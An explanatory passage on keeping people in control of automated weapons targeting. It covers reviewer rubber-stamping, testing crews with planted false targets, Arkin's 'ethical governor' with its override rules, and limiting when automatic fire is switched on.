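The control should make refusing at least as easy as approving. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve. Operators also have to know what they are overriding. Kahn and colleagues recount that Boeing added software to the 737 Max that pilots could override, but didn't explain it to them properly. Two of the airliners then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Patriot director had a similar problem, and a clear display of the current mode would not have slowed him down.

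### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that where reviewers would expect to disagree with the machine sometimes, a refusal rate consistently below 5 per cent may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It acknowledges that an accurate machine would produce the same figure. The two invented crews below each refuse nine of every 1,000 recommendations, and neither ever refuses a correct one.

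| | Machine's errors per 1,000 | Share the crew catches | Refusals | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful crew | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Poor machine, careless crew | 50 | 18% | 9 | 41 |

Testers can tell the crews apart by planting errors. If they slip 50 wrong recommendations into each crew's work, the careful crew should catch about 45 and the careless one about nine. Testers can then estimate the machine's error rate by dividing each crew's ordinary refusal rate by the share of planted errors it catches, which gives 1 per cent for the careful crew and 5 per cent for the careless one. They should also plant correct recommendations to find out whether a crew refuses too often.

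A military could test its reviewers by adding false targets to their queue, as long as a lock prevented those targets from becoming orders. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its X-ray operators in a similar way, by adding images of fictional guns and explosives to the scans of real bags, according to GAO (2016), the US congressional watchdog. This would be dangerous on a live missile battery, since a false track led to the launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot. Those crews would need a simulator, where they may know they are being tested and behave better than usual.

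Measuring the catch rate accurately also takes many trials. A crew that catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80 per cent, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The test covers only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. Records of real strikes can supply others, and the Australian article proposes that units record the AI model, its confidence and the evidence people used to verify each target.

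### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed reversing the usual roles, so that the machine can block an attack and people may overrule it. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between a robot's decision to attack and its weapons. It allows an attack only if the laws of war do not prohibit it and the mission's rules require it.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe two kinds of override. One operator can stop an attack that the governor has allowed, immediately and without explanation. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared this to "a big red button that says 'don't shoot'". Two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must separately authorise firing when the governor has refused. The operator must first read and tick off each rule she may be breaking, and the system reports the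 override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

This design slows only the attacks the machine classifies as forbidden or unnecessary. It also makes deference less dangerous to civilians, because an operator who accepts a refusal kills nobody, though she may leave her own side unprotected. C-RAM already does a little of this when it aborts an engagement that might endanger friendly aircraft.

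But the governor can't correct a wrong label. If a battery's computer classifies an airliner as a missile, the governor won't apply the rule against attacking airliners. In one test scenario, fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the prototype correctly warned that attacking them there was prohibited. The scenario assumed that the robot had already identified the fighters and the place. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that Arkin himself saw "daunting problems" in building machines that could recognise targets well enough.

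Requiring two people wouldn't always help either. On the Vincennes, a governor using Aegis's data might have flagged that the supposed attacker was climbing. But Captain Rogers and Admiral Less had both agreed to the attack, so they could have supplied the two authorisations.

### When the decision has to come before activation

Some attacks happen too fast for any of these measures to help. Talbert accepts that missile defence and swarm interception may have to run at machine speed, and no training or display can give an operator more time than the missile takes to arrive. The human decision that matters is then whether to switch the weapon on, where, against what and for how long.

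Arkin and his colleagues designed a procedure for the operator to complete before a mission. The system first confirms that her training is valid. She then reads and ticks each rule that requires the robot to use lethal force, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and types her name to accept responsibility. This makes it harder for her to claim later that she didn't know what the robot would do. But people can tick boxes as automatically as they approve targets, and the first trial tested only whether the software displayed the right rules.

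Limits on the weapon itself offer firmer protection if they are tight enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such limits "boxed autonomy" and point to Israel's Harpy, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. That is long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school.

The commander of the battery beside the airfield could close the nearest air route, confine automatic fire to one sector and to objects falling like shells, and switch it on only after warning of a raid. If raids last 20 minutes a day, automatic mode would be on for one seventy-second of the day instead of all day. This works only if the warning arrives early enough and someone checks before each activation that the route is still closed. The operator still needs an off switch, because she might be able to stop a second shot at a stray airliner even if she is too late to stop the first.
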